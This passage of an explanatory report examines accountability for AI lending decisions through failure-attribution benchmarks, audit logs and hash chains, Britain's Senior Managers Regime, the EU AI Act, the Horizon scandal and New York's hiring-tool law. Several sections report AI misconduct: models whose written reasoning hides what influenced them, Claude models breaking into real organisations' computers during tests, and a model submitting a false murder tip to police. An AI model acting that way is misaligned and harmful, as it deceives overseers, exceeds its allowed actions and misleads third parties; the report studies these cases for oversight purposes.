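| Full logs, without reruns (Chen and colleagues) | 66% | 30% |
| Very long logs (Zhang and colleagues) | 51% | 24% |

Methods for finding the faulty step can score much higher when researchers create the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, fast program that found the step with the inserted error in about 90% of the text-based cases. The same method found the faulty step in 27% of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. Its accuracy on inserted errors also fell to 49%, no better than always choosing the last step, when the agents ran on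 software it hadn't seen in training. A lender should therefore be wary of a supplier that quotes only results for inserted errors.

Some of the low scores reflect disagreement about the right answer. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One expert might think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepted that it started by writing code. The paper found that models did far better than chance when compared with the full range of expert opinion. The people who labelled logs for Zhang and colleagues also disagreed often. Two of them chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons, and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%.

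The benchmarks define responsibility differently. Suppose one agent misreads an applicant's income and a second agent, assigned to check the figures, misses the mistake. Zhang and colleagues blame the first agent because it introduced an error that nobody repaired, while Chen and colleagues blame the checker because the mistake could still be fixed until the check failed. If the checker were one of the lender's human reviewers, the second definition would put her in Elish's crumple zone.

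Investigators can currently use tracing tools to choose where to look first, but the tools aren't good enough to determine whom to discipline. They also identify an agent rather than a person, so the lender still needs a map showing who is accountable for each agent.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British banks have had to keep responsibility maps since 2016. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which was introduced in response, a regulator must approve people before they take certain senior jobs. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, and the bank's map shows how the statements fit together. The regulators also list responsibilities that every bank must assign to a senior manager.

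If a bank breaks a rule, the regulator can use the responsibility map to look up which manager was in charge of that area, and take action against her if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they took such steps, but changed the law so that the regulator has to prove they didn't. The map is close to a formal rule, while "reasonable steps" is a legal standard. Combining them is sensible because the map prevents arguments about whom to ask, and the standard lets the regulator consider what the manager knew and could have done.

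The regime also provides much of what R2 lacks. A forum can question the manager and fine or ban her, and her signature is some evidence that she accepted the role. The regime names a few senior people for areas of business, rather than someone for every output.

Penalties have been rare. By April 2023, seven years into the regime, regulators had by most counts fined only two senior managers under it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He had done this himself, so identifying him did not require a responsibility map. A few more cases have followed. In one, a tribunal in 2025 upheld a ban on Staley for misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

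When the retail bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure the main supplier was ready. Abarca hadn't built the system, but he was responsible for supervising the supplier and could have demanded better evidence before the move. A lender that buys its AI from another company could give one of its managers the same duty.

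Two fines could mean that managers became more careful or that the regulators rarely pursued them. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. That is encouraging, but the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. The regime fairly clearly made banks record who was in charge of what, but the evidence that it reduced misconduct is much weaker.

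### Duties along the AI supply chain

The EU's AI Act divides duties between companies rather than individuals. The provider that develops a high-risk system must test it, document it and design it to keep logs. The deployer that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control. It must also assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. A deployer can become the provider and take on those duties too, for example if a lender puts its own name on a scoring system or substantially modifies it.

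The deployer must give a refused applicant any explanation the Act entitles them to. But Jankov and Piernot (2026) argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision "often does not hold the evidence it needs to do so". A lender may depend on a software supplier, which depends on a cloud company and on the developer of the underlying model. The lender's records often show the AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved or the thresholds in force. If the supplier has updated the model, it may be impossible to tell which version was used to refuse the applicant.

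The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this argument, since investigators who saw only outputs found far fewer of the decisive steps. The EU's highest court faced a similar problem in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. If the bank's refusal had been the only automated decision, the applicant would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision when the bank relied heavily on it, so the duty to explain fell on SCHUFA, which had the evidence.

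The AI Act relies more on contracts. It requires providers of high-risk systems and most of their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. A lender can ask for similar terms, such as a record of the model version behind every decision and a copy within five days of a request. A program could check whether the records arrive. But a small lender has little bargaining power with a large AI company and may have to accept whatever records the company offers.

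### Air Canada's chatbot

A customer may not need a responsibility map if the law makes the company liable no matter who inside it was at fault. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. This was wrong, because the airline didn't give the discount for trips already taken. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused the discount.

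In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's answer. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

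The tribunal never asked which employee had written, tested or approved the chatbot. Air Canada couldn't avoid liability by arguing that many people were involved or that the chatbot was unpredictable, and no junior employee had to take the blame. For someone like Moffatt, this works better than R2, because the company can pay and the customer doesn't have to find out how it is organised. Air Canada would still benefit from a responsibility map, since somebody has to correct the chatbot before it misleads another customer.

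The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the airline's website contradicted it. But an applicant the lender wrongly refuses sees only the refusal, and needs the lender's records to show what went wrong.

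## What audit logs record and what they leave out

An applicant who disputes a refusal has to rely on records that the lender made and keeps. R3 requires the lender to keep its log for six months but doesn't require anyone to read it.

### How a log is made

A program writes a log entry only where a programmer has added an instruction to do so. In the loan system, one such instruction might run after each decision and store the time, the application number, the result and the estimated chance of error. If nobody adds a similar instruction to the code that fetches credit files, the log won't show which file the system used.

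Several companies may hold separate records of one loan refusal. The lender's system records the decision, the credit bureau records the request for a score, and the supplier of an AI model may record the model's input and output text. An investigator can match these records easily only if all three companies store the same reference number.

A commentary from ISACA, an association for people who audit computer systems, argues that a company that stores only the question and the answer has a transcript rather than an audit trail. In its example, an AI assistant correctly answers an employee's question about executive pay, using data the employee had no right to see. The transcript doesn't show the fault. To find it, an auditor also needs to know what data the assistant retrieved, whether the employee had permission to use them, which safeguards were active, and which versions of the model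 and data were in use. For R1, the log also needs to include the threshold in force. Otherwise, nobody could tell later whether a 4% estimate went unreviewed under a 5% threshold or a 10% one.

### What a chain of hashes proves

The lender could also alter its log after an applicant complains. A chain of hashes makes such changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short code, and it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same code. The program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

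```
h1 = H(e1)
h2 = H(h1, e2)
h3 = H(h2, e3)
```

Suppose e2 records an estimate of 6% and an employee changes it to 4%. This changes h2, h3 and every later hash, so an auditor who recomputes the chain will see that it no longer matches the stored hashes.

However, the employee could quickly recompute the stored hashes too. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone outside the lender's control keeps a copy of a recent hash. If the lender sends the latest hash to its regulator every midnight, the regulator can detect whether anyone later alters or deletes an entry from before that midnight, but an employee could still change an entry undetected on the afternoon she made it.

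Even with the regulator's copy, the chain doesn't prove that any entry was true. If the system writes 4% when it estimated 6%, the chain preserves the false figure. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because an event the program never recorded leaves no gap. Numbering the entries doesn't help, since the program numbers only what it writes. An auditor looking for omissions still needs an outside source. If the credit bureau charged the lender for 10,000 scores and the log contains 9,940 decisions, the lender should explain the other 60, though some applicants may have withdrawn.

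### Logging duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates in use. For most systems, including a lender's, the provider must work out which events serve those purposes. The article is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must at least include when each use began and ended, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

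Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer. Banks keep these logs with the documents that financial law already requires. Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control, so they may not cover a log that only the supplier of an underlying model controls. The six-month minimum is short compared with the ten years for which providers must keep their technical documentation. An applicant who learns after a year that the lender's system misread her file might find that the log of her case is gone, even though the system's documentation is still available.

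A technical standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, should eventually fill in some of the detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting it, and it reached the draft international standard stage in 2025. The European bodies responsible for the Act's technical standards missed their original deadline of April 2025, which was one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. A provider that follows a European technical standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the EU has published a reference to that standard.

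### Checking a rule against an incomplete log

An incomplete log can still be useful, as long as whoever checks it doesn't treat a missing fact as false. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) describes a procedure that marks each basic statement as true, false or unknown. It takes a log and a rule written in temporal logic, checks every part of the rule that the log can decide, and returns a shorter rule containing only the rest. People can then check the remaining parts themselves or run the procedure again when the log has grown.

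Suppose the lender refuses application 4417 on 1 March, with an estimated 6% chance of error. R1 requires a qualified person to decide the case before the refusal. Suppose also that the lender has adopted the fourth rule suggested earlier, so it has 30 days to send the applicant a letter explaining the refusal. An auditor runs the procedure on 5 March and again on 1 April.

| Statement | 5 March | 1 April |
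|---|---|---|
| The refusal took effect with an estimate above 5% | True | True |
| A person decided the case first | True (reviewer 12) | True (reviewer 12) |
| Reviewer 12 was qualified | Unknown | Unknown |
| The lender sent a letter within 30 days | Unknown | True (18 March) |
| The letter explained the refusal | Unknown | Unknown |

On 1 April the procedure returns this:

```
qualified(reviewer 12) AND explains(letter, refusal)
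```

The auditor now only has to answer two questions instead of reading a whole file. If the lender connected its list of licence holders to the log, the procedure could resolve the first question too, but someone would still have to read the letter.

If the log showed no letter by 1 April, that would prove a breach only if the log were complete, meaning that the lender records every letter it sends. If an outside printing company sends some of the letters and its records haven't arrived, it is still unknown whether there was a breach.

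Garg and colleagues proved that the procedure always finishes, and that any longer version of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the shorter rule. They then considered the 84 clauses on sending medical information in HIPAA, an American health privacy law. By their estimate, the procedure could settle every basic statement automatically in 17 of the clauses, and at least 80% of the basic statements in another 24. The other 43, about half, would leave more to people. In one of their examples, a hospital must answer a patient's request as soon as feasible and within 30 days. A program can check the 30-day limit, but a person has to judge whether the hospital could feasibly have answered sooner.

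The procedure also assumes that the log's entries are accurate. In the hospital example, each message has a label indicating whose information it contains, and the paper acknowledges that the label may be wrong.

### What happened, what caused it and what justified it

A regulator can get a fairly good account of what happened to application 4417 from the log, if its entries are true: the system proposed a refusal, reviewer 12 agreed, and the lender sent a letter.

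The regulator may also want to know what caused the refusal. If the applicant's bank statements show no salary for two months, the lender could fill in the missing payments and run the system again to see whether the decision changes. The lender can do this only if it kept the original data and the exact version of the model, neither of which a log of decisions alone would include.

No record of the system's operations, however detailed, can show whether the refusal was justified. If the applicant was on unpaid parental leave in those two months, somebody has to decide whether a lender may count that against her. That decision depends on the law and on what the lender owes its applicants.

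A company can log the reasoning that some AI models write out before they answer, but this apparent justification may leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it in 39%. Similarly, a lending model could be influenced by an applicant's address but write only about her income.

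In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of unfaithful reasoning ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model and the test.

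Later in 2025, METR reported a more hopeful result. When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a quick judgement the model can make without writing. All these figures come from models that companies have since replaced.

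Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this false. In at least one transcript, believing this can't have been the whole cause of the attack, although someone reading the transcripts might conclude that it was. When Anthropic edited that transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

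Even if the model's stated reasoning were perfectly faithful, the regulator would learn from it only why the model refused the applicant. "She had no salary for two months" may be an accurate report of a bad reason, and the lender would still have to justify refusing her on that basis.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Courts have sometimes trusted computer records far more than they should. In Britain, this led to one of the country's worst miscarriages of justice, which involved ordinary accounting software with bugs, not AI.

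The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, a system built by the computer company ICL (later part of Fujitsu), in its branches in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and were liable under their contracts for losses. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. When a subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office treated the difference as missing money. Many subpostmasters covered the difference from their savings, and the Post Office prosecuted others for theft, fraud or false accounting.

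Some of the money shown as missing in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had never existed. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, for example, a subpostmaster tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded four deliveries. Its records then showed £24,000 more than the branch held. A hash chain would have preserved all four entries, since nobody altered them afterwards. Horizon had protections of this kind. In its standard witness statements, Fujitsu told courts that the archived records carried digital seals and sequence numbers, and that staff checked both when they retrieved the records.

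Fujitsu's engineers could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts remotely, and some of these appeared under the subpostmaster's own user name. The Post Office denied for years that anyone could do this.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, phoned the Post Office's helpline about 90 times over unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court found that Horizon had worked properly and that the shortfall was real. The legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data but never got enough to find out what had gone wrong.

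The law made such cases hard to defend. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the rule. Courts then returned to an old presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The evidence subpostmasters needed was in Fujitsu's records of known errors, which they couldn't see and mostly didn't know about. The Post Office often prosecuted without obtaining the detailed transaction data.

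A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original Horizon was not remotely robust and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to justice. Counts of the convictions vary. The Post Office brought about 700 of the cases itself, and those brought by other prosecutors raise the total to more than 900. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, put the total at about 1,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024, and Scotland passed its own law.

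The government moved more slowly on the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change it, and suggested that a reform should cover evidence generated by software but exclude material such as digital photographs and breathalyser readings. The presumption still applied at the start of 2026. Paul Marshall, a barrister who represented some of the subpostmasters, had proposed an alternative in 2020 with a group of computer scientists and lawyers. Anyone relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known faults, and would have to prove the record reliable if those faults raised a real doubt. This seems a sensible compromise, because requiring full proof every time would slow the many cases in which nobody doubts the record.

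A lender could do the same with R3 by handing over its list of known errors in the system whenever it relied on its log against an applicant or one of its own reviewers. For most of two decades, nobody held the Post Office accountable for Horizon, even though subpostmasters had to answer to the courts for what Horizon recorded.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

With Horizon, people relied on false records. A record can also be accurate and do no good for months because nobody looks at it.

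On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen websites. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that at 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a tip about a real case. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", it wrote, adding a street name from the page. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive". The instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, and they left the model to judge which submissions were "destructive".

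At least three records of the tip existed.

| Record | When somebody noticed it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's log of the test | 28 September, after 72 days |
| The tip in the police website's records | After Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip |
| The email notifying the police of the tip | Also after Anthropic's warning, still in the spam folder |

The police had not known about the tip until then, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No detective acted on it, because the system had marked it as spam. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detecting it took 72 of the 81 days. The other nine are harder to excuse, because Anthropic shut down the test on the day it found the tip and so already knew enough to warn the police. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything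 Destructive* (2026), a blog's account of the case, quotes the company as saying it told the police as soon as its technical review was complete.

Novaknown also reports that Anthropic had been reviewing old test logs since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered less risky until last. This order was reasonable, but it delayed the review of the log of the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls the real-world impact of this and similar cases minimal. That is true of the outcome in Philadelphia, though mostly because of the spam filter. Anthropic has since cut off internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

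There are so many logs that they are likely to be read late. In its review of the break-ins, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. At one minute each, reviewing those would have taken one person about 100 years. The company published these results on 9 September, 19 days before it found the tip. A search for break-ins could easily have missed a polite message on a public form.

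Companies will therefore have to use AI to read most of their logs. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the same system may then both act and produce the explanation and checks that justify its action. A lender could reduce this risk by having a different company's model read the log, and by planting known errors in the log to see how many the model finds.

### The costs of recording everything

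The lender could respond by recording more. If each of its 10,000 daily decisions produced 30 entries, the log would hold about 54 million entries after six months. They would include people's salaries, debts and spending, and perhaps illnesses that applicants mentioned to explain a missed payment. A thief who copied the log would get all of this.

Data-protection law also requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, but deleting an entry breaks a chain of hashes. The usual solution is to store the personal data separately, combine it with a long random number, and put only a hash of the result in the chain. The random number prevents anyone from identifying the data by hashing likely guesses. The lender can later delete both the data and the random number without breaking the chain, but nobody can then use that entry to investigate the refusal.

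Detailed logs also put employees under surveillance. A record of how long each reviewer kept a file open would reveal someone who approves refusals in four seconds, but it would also show her manager every pause. She could defeat it by leaving a file open without reading it. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

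The effort may not even help the people affected. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed that the system kept a record of its actions, but only two clearly described how to undo the effects of a wrong action, and only one described how somebody could challenge it. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have procedures they don't publish, so these counts aren't estimates of how common such procedures are. But R3 also covers recording actions better than undoing or challenging them.

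Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving people different views of one record, linked by a common reference number. Developers would see the technical details, and auditors would see the permissions and the version of the rules in force. Someone affected by an action would see that action, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. The applicant wouldn't need to see 54 million entries about other people. But the lender would decide what goes into her view and could leave out anything embarrassing, so an auditor should be able to compare her view with the full record.

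### Proving compliance without showing the data

A lender may not want to show its model or its customers' data even to an auditor, since competitors could copy the model. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to audits of AI systems, with financial risk models as the main example.

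The lender first rewrites the calculation as a long series of additions and multiplications, C. It then proves that it knows some secret w for which

```
C(x, w) = y
```

Here x is public information, such as a hash of the approved model, and y is the public result, such as "refused, with an estimate below 5%". The secret w contains the model and the applicant's data. If the proof is valid, the auditor knows that the lender used the approved model to produce this result from the data in w. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the Volkswagen scandal as an example of the deception that such proofs could expose.

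These proofs take a lot of computation, so Scaramuzza and colleagues recommend full proofs mainly for audits on request. For a constant stream of decisions, they describe a cheaper method by Guo and colleagues, which proves a random sample and ties the rest to a chain of hashes. Suppose the lender has to prove 1% of its decisions, chosen at random after it has fixed its records, and that it used an unapproved model for 50 decisions a day. The chance of catching at least one of them is

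```
1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%
```

on any one day, and more than 99% over ten days. That is probably enough to deter a lender that expects somebody to act on the result.

A zero-knowledge proof is better evidence of what the software did than a log entry, but it shares some of the log's limits. It doesn't show that the applicant's data were correct unless somebody trustworthy, such as her bank, signed them first. It also doesn't show that the approved model is good. The lender can prove that it applied the model faithfully to every self-employed applicant even if the model's estimates for them are far too low.

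Secrecy also makes it harder for a forum to question the lender. A regulator who receives only a valid proof can't tell that the applicant's two months without salary were parental leave, because the proof hides her bank statements. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit routine checks that the lender used the approved model and the declared threshold. When somebody disputes a particular refusal, the regulator should be able to read the applicant's file.

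## What happens to precise rules when inspection and penalties are weak

A regulator with the power to read an applicant's file still needs staff to read it and a reason to choose it. New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its law uses exact arithmetic to specify much of what employers must do, but the city has had little capacity to check compliance.

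### New York's law on hiring software

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

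The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

```
impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group
```

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

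American employers pay attention to ratios below 0.8 because, under the four-fifths rule of thumb, such ratios suggest discrimination and call for a closer look. Only one ratio in the city's example is that low. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave this ratio out because these women make up less than 2% of the data.

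The ratios can also hide discrimination in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's example appears to merge data from different positions and even employers. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for engineering jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The ratio for women in engineering is 0.5, but merging the data for both jobs raises it to 1.

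Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

The definition of a covered tool gives employers the most room to avoid the law. Under the city's rule, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives 40 points for the software's score, 30 for an interview and 30 for experience. If the employer changes the weights to 35, 35 and 30, the law probably no longer applies, although the same software still scores the same people. A program could easily check these weights, but only the employer knows them.

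An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to 500 dollars for the first violation and 500 to 1,500 dollars for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could cost almost 550,000 dollars, plus any fines for missed notices. On paper, these penalties are enough to worry most employers.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13, including 11 employers that had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

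The students found no published audit for 95% of employers, but the study can't establish how many of those employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, may be withholding a completed audit, or may have posted one where the students didn't look. Employers can also send their notices by email or post, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for any jobs. Some of these explanations are lawful and others are not, and nobody outside the company can tell which is true. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not the ones that break the law.

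Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, emailed the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published figures look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet staff at auditing firms told interviewers for a companion study that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then chose not to publish it. An employer with a bad result has reason not to publish, because a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or the federal government to sue. In the earlier inequality, publishing a bad result raises c, the cost of keeping the rule, well above the price of the audit.

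The students searched only four months after enforcement began, and their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates. But the numbers were still low when Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had one.

The law did change what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had avoided the tools even though nobody was enforcing it. One employer also told the Cornell researchers that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants is unclear, because no law requires employers to publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters.

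### What the city's inspectors missed

The department relied mainly on complaints, which was always unlikely to work because a rejected applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that a tool scored her. In June 2025 Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council that the department had not received many complaints. The commissioner also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law, and took an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

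In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). So the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying.

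The department had also examined 32 bias audits that companies had posted, and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32, they found at least 17 potential problems, though some of those may turn out to be lawful. According to DLA Piper, the department's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The city was therefore unlikely to look at a faulty audit, or to notice the fault if it did, so a fine of 1,500 dollars a day would do little to deter employers.

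The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better complaint handling, staff training and live demonstrations of the tools. It has also had a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, since January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists his early cases, including a judgment against an employment agency for more than $2.2 million in penalties and a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms. None of these cases concerns Local Law 144, but the department can clearly impose large penalties when victims complain and its staff know the relevant law.

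By November 2026 the mayor had given the department more money, more staff and a data analysis division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to inventory their hiring tools. The text of the law has changed less than the department that enforces it. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside the department, with a complaints portal, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026).

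### Why a vendor does only what customers can see

Most employers and lenders buy their AI systems from vendors, so vendors' incentives matter a great deal. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) study these incentives with a three-stage mathematical model, which can be applied to a lender that buys its loan system from a vendor.

1. The vendor chooses how easy the system is to audit, and how much to spend on making it less harmful. Customers buy only systems that reach a minimum level of auditability, such as having the right documents and test results.
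2. The lender buys the system and decides how closely to monitor it. If the lender finds evidence of harm, it can recover some of its losses from the vendor. But it can recover less if leaving the vendor would be expensive, because its threats are then less credible.
3. The system may cause harm. The vendor pays a penalty only if there is enough evidence, which is more likely when the system is easy to audit and the lender monitors it closely.

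We can solve the model by starting with the lender, which monitors until further checks would cost more than they are likely to recover. A lender that has built its whole business around one vendor's system can't do much about the problems it finds, so it monitors less.

A vendor that expects weak inspection and penalties makes its system only auditable enough to sell, because more openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. It also spends on reducing harm only until the next improvement would cost more than it saves in expected penalties, so it stops earlier when evidence for a penalty is unlikely. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible requirement but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

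Their numerical example starts with a 60% chance of harm and a minimum auditability of 0.2, and sets almost everything else to 1. Let m be the lender's monitoring, e the amount by which the vendor reduces the chance of harm, s the cost of switching vendors, and D the extra risk of penalties that independent audits create. Then

```
m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)
e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + D        (but never more than 0.6)
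```

In the first equation, the lender monitors more when more harm remains and less when switching is expensive. In the second, the vendor does more when evidence is more likely. The first three rows below are Burnat and Davidson's results, and the fourth follows from their formula for the weakest audits that would remove all the harm.

| Setting | s | D | Monitoring (m) | Harm reduction (e) | Remaining chance of harm |
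|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to leave, no independent audits | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to leave, no independent audits | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to leave, very strong audits | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Hard to leave, strong audits | 9 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Making it easier to leave reduces the chance of harm from 37% to 27%. The fourth row shows that audits alone would have been enough, so the third row is not evidence that the two reforms work together.

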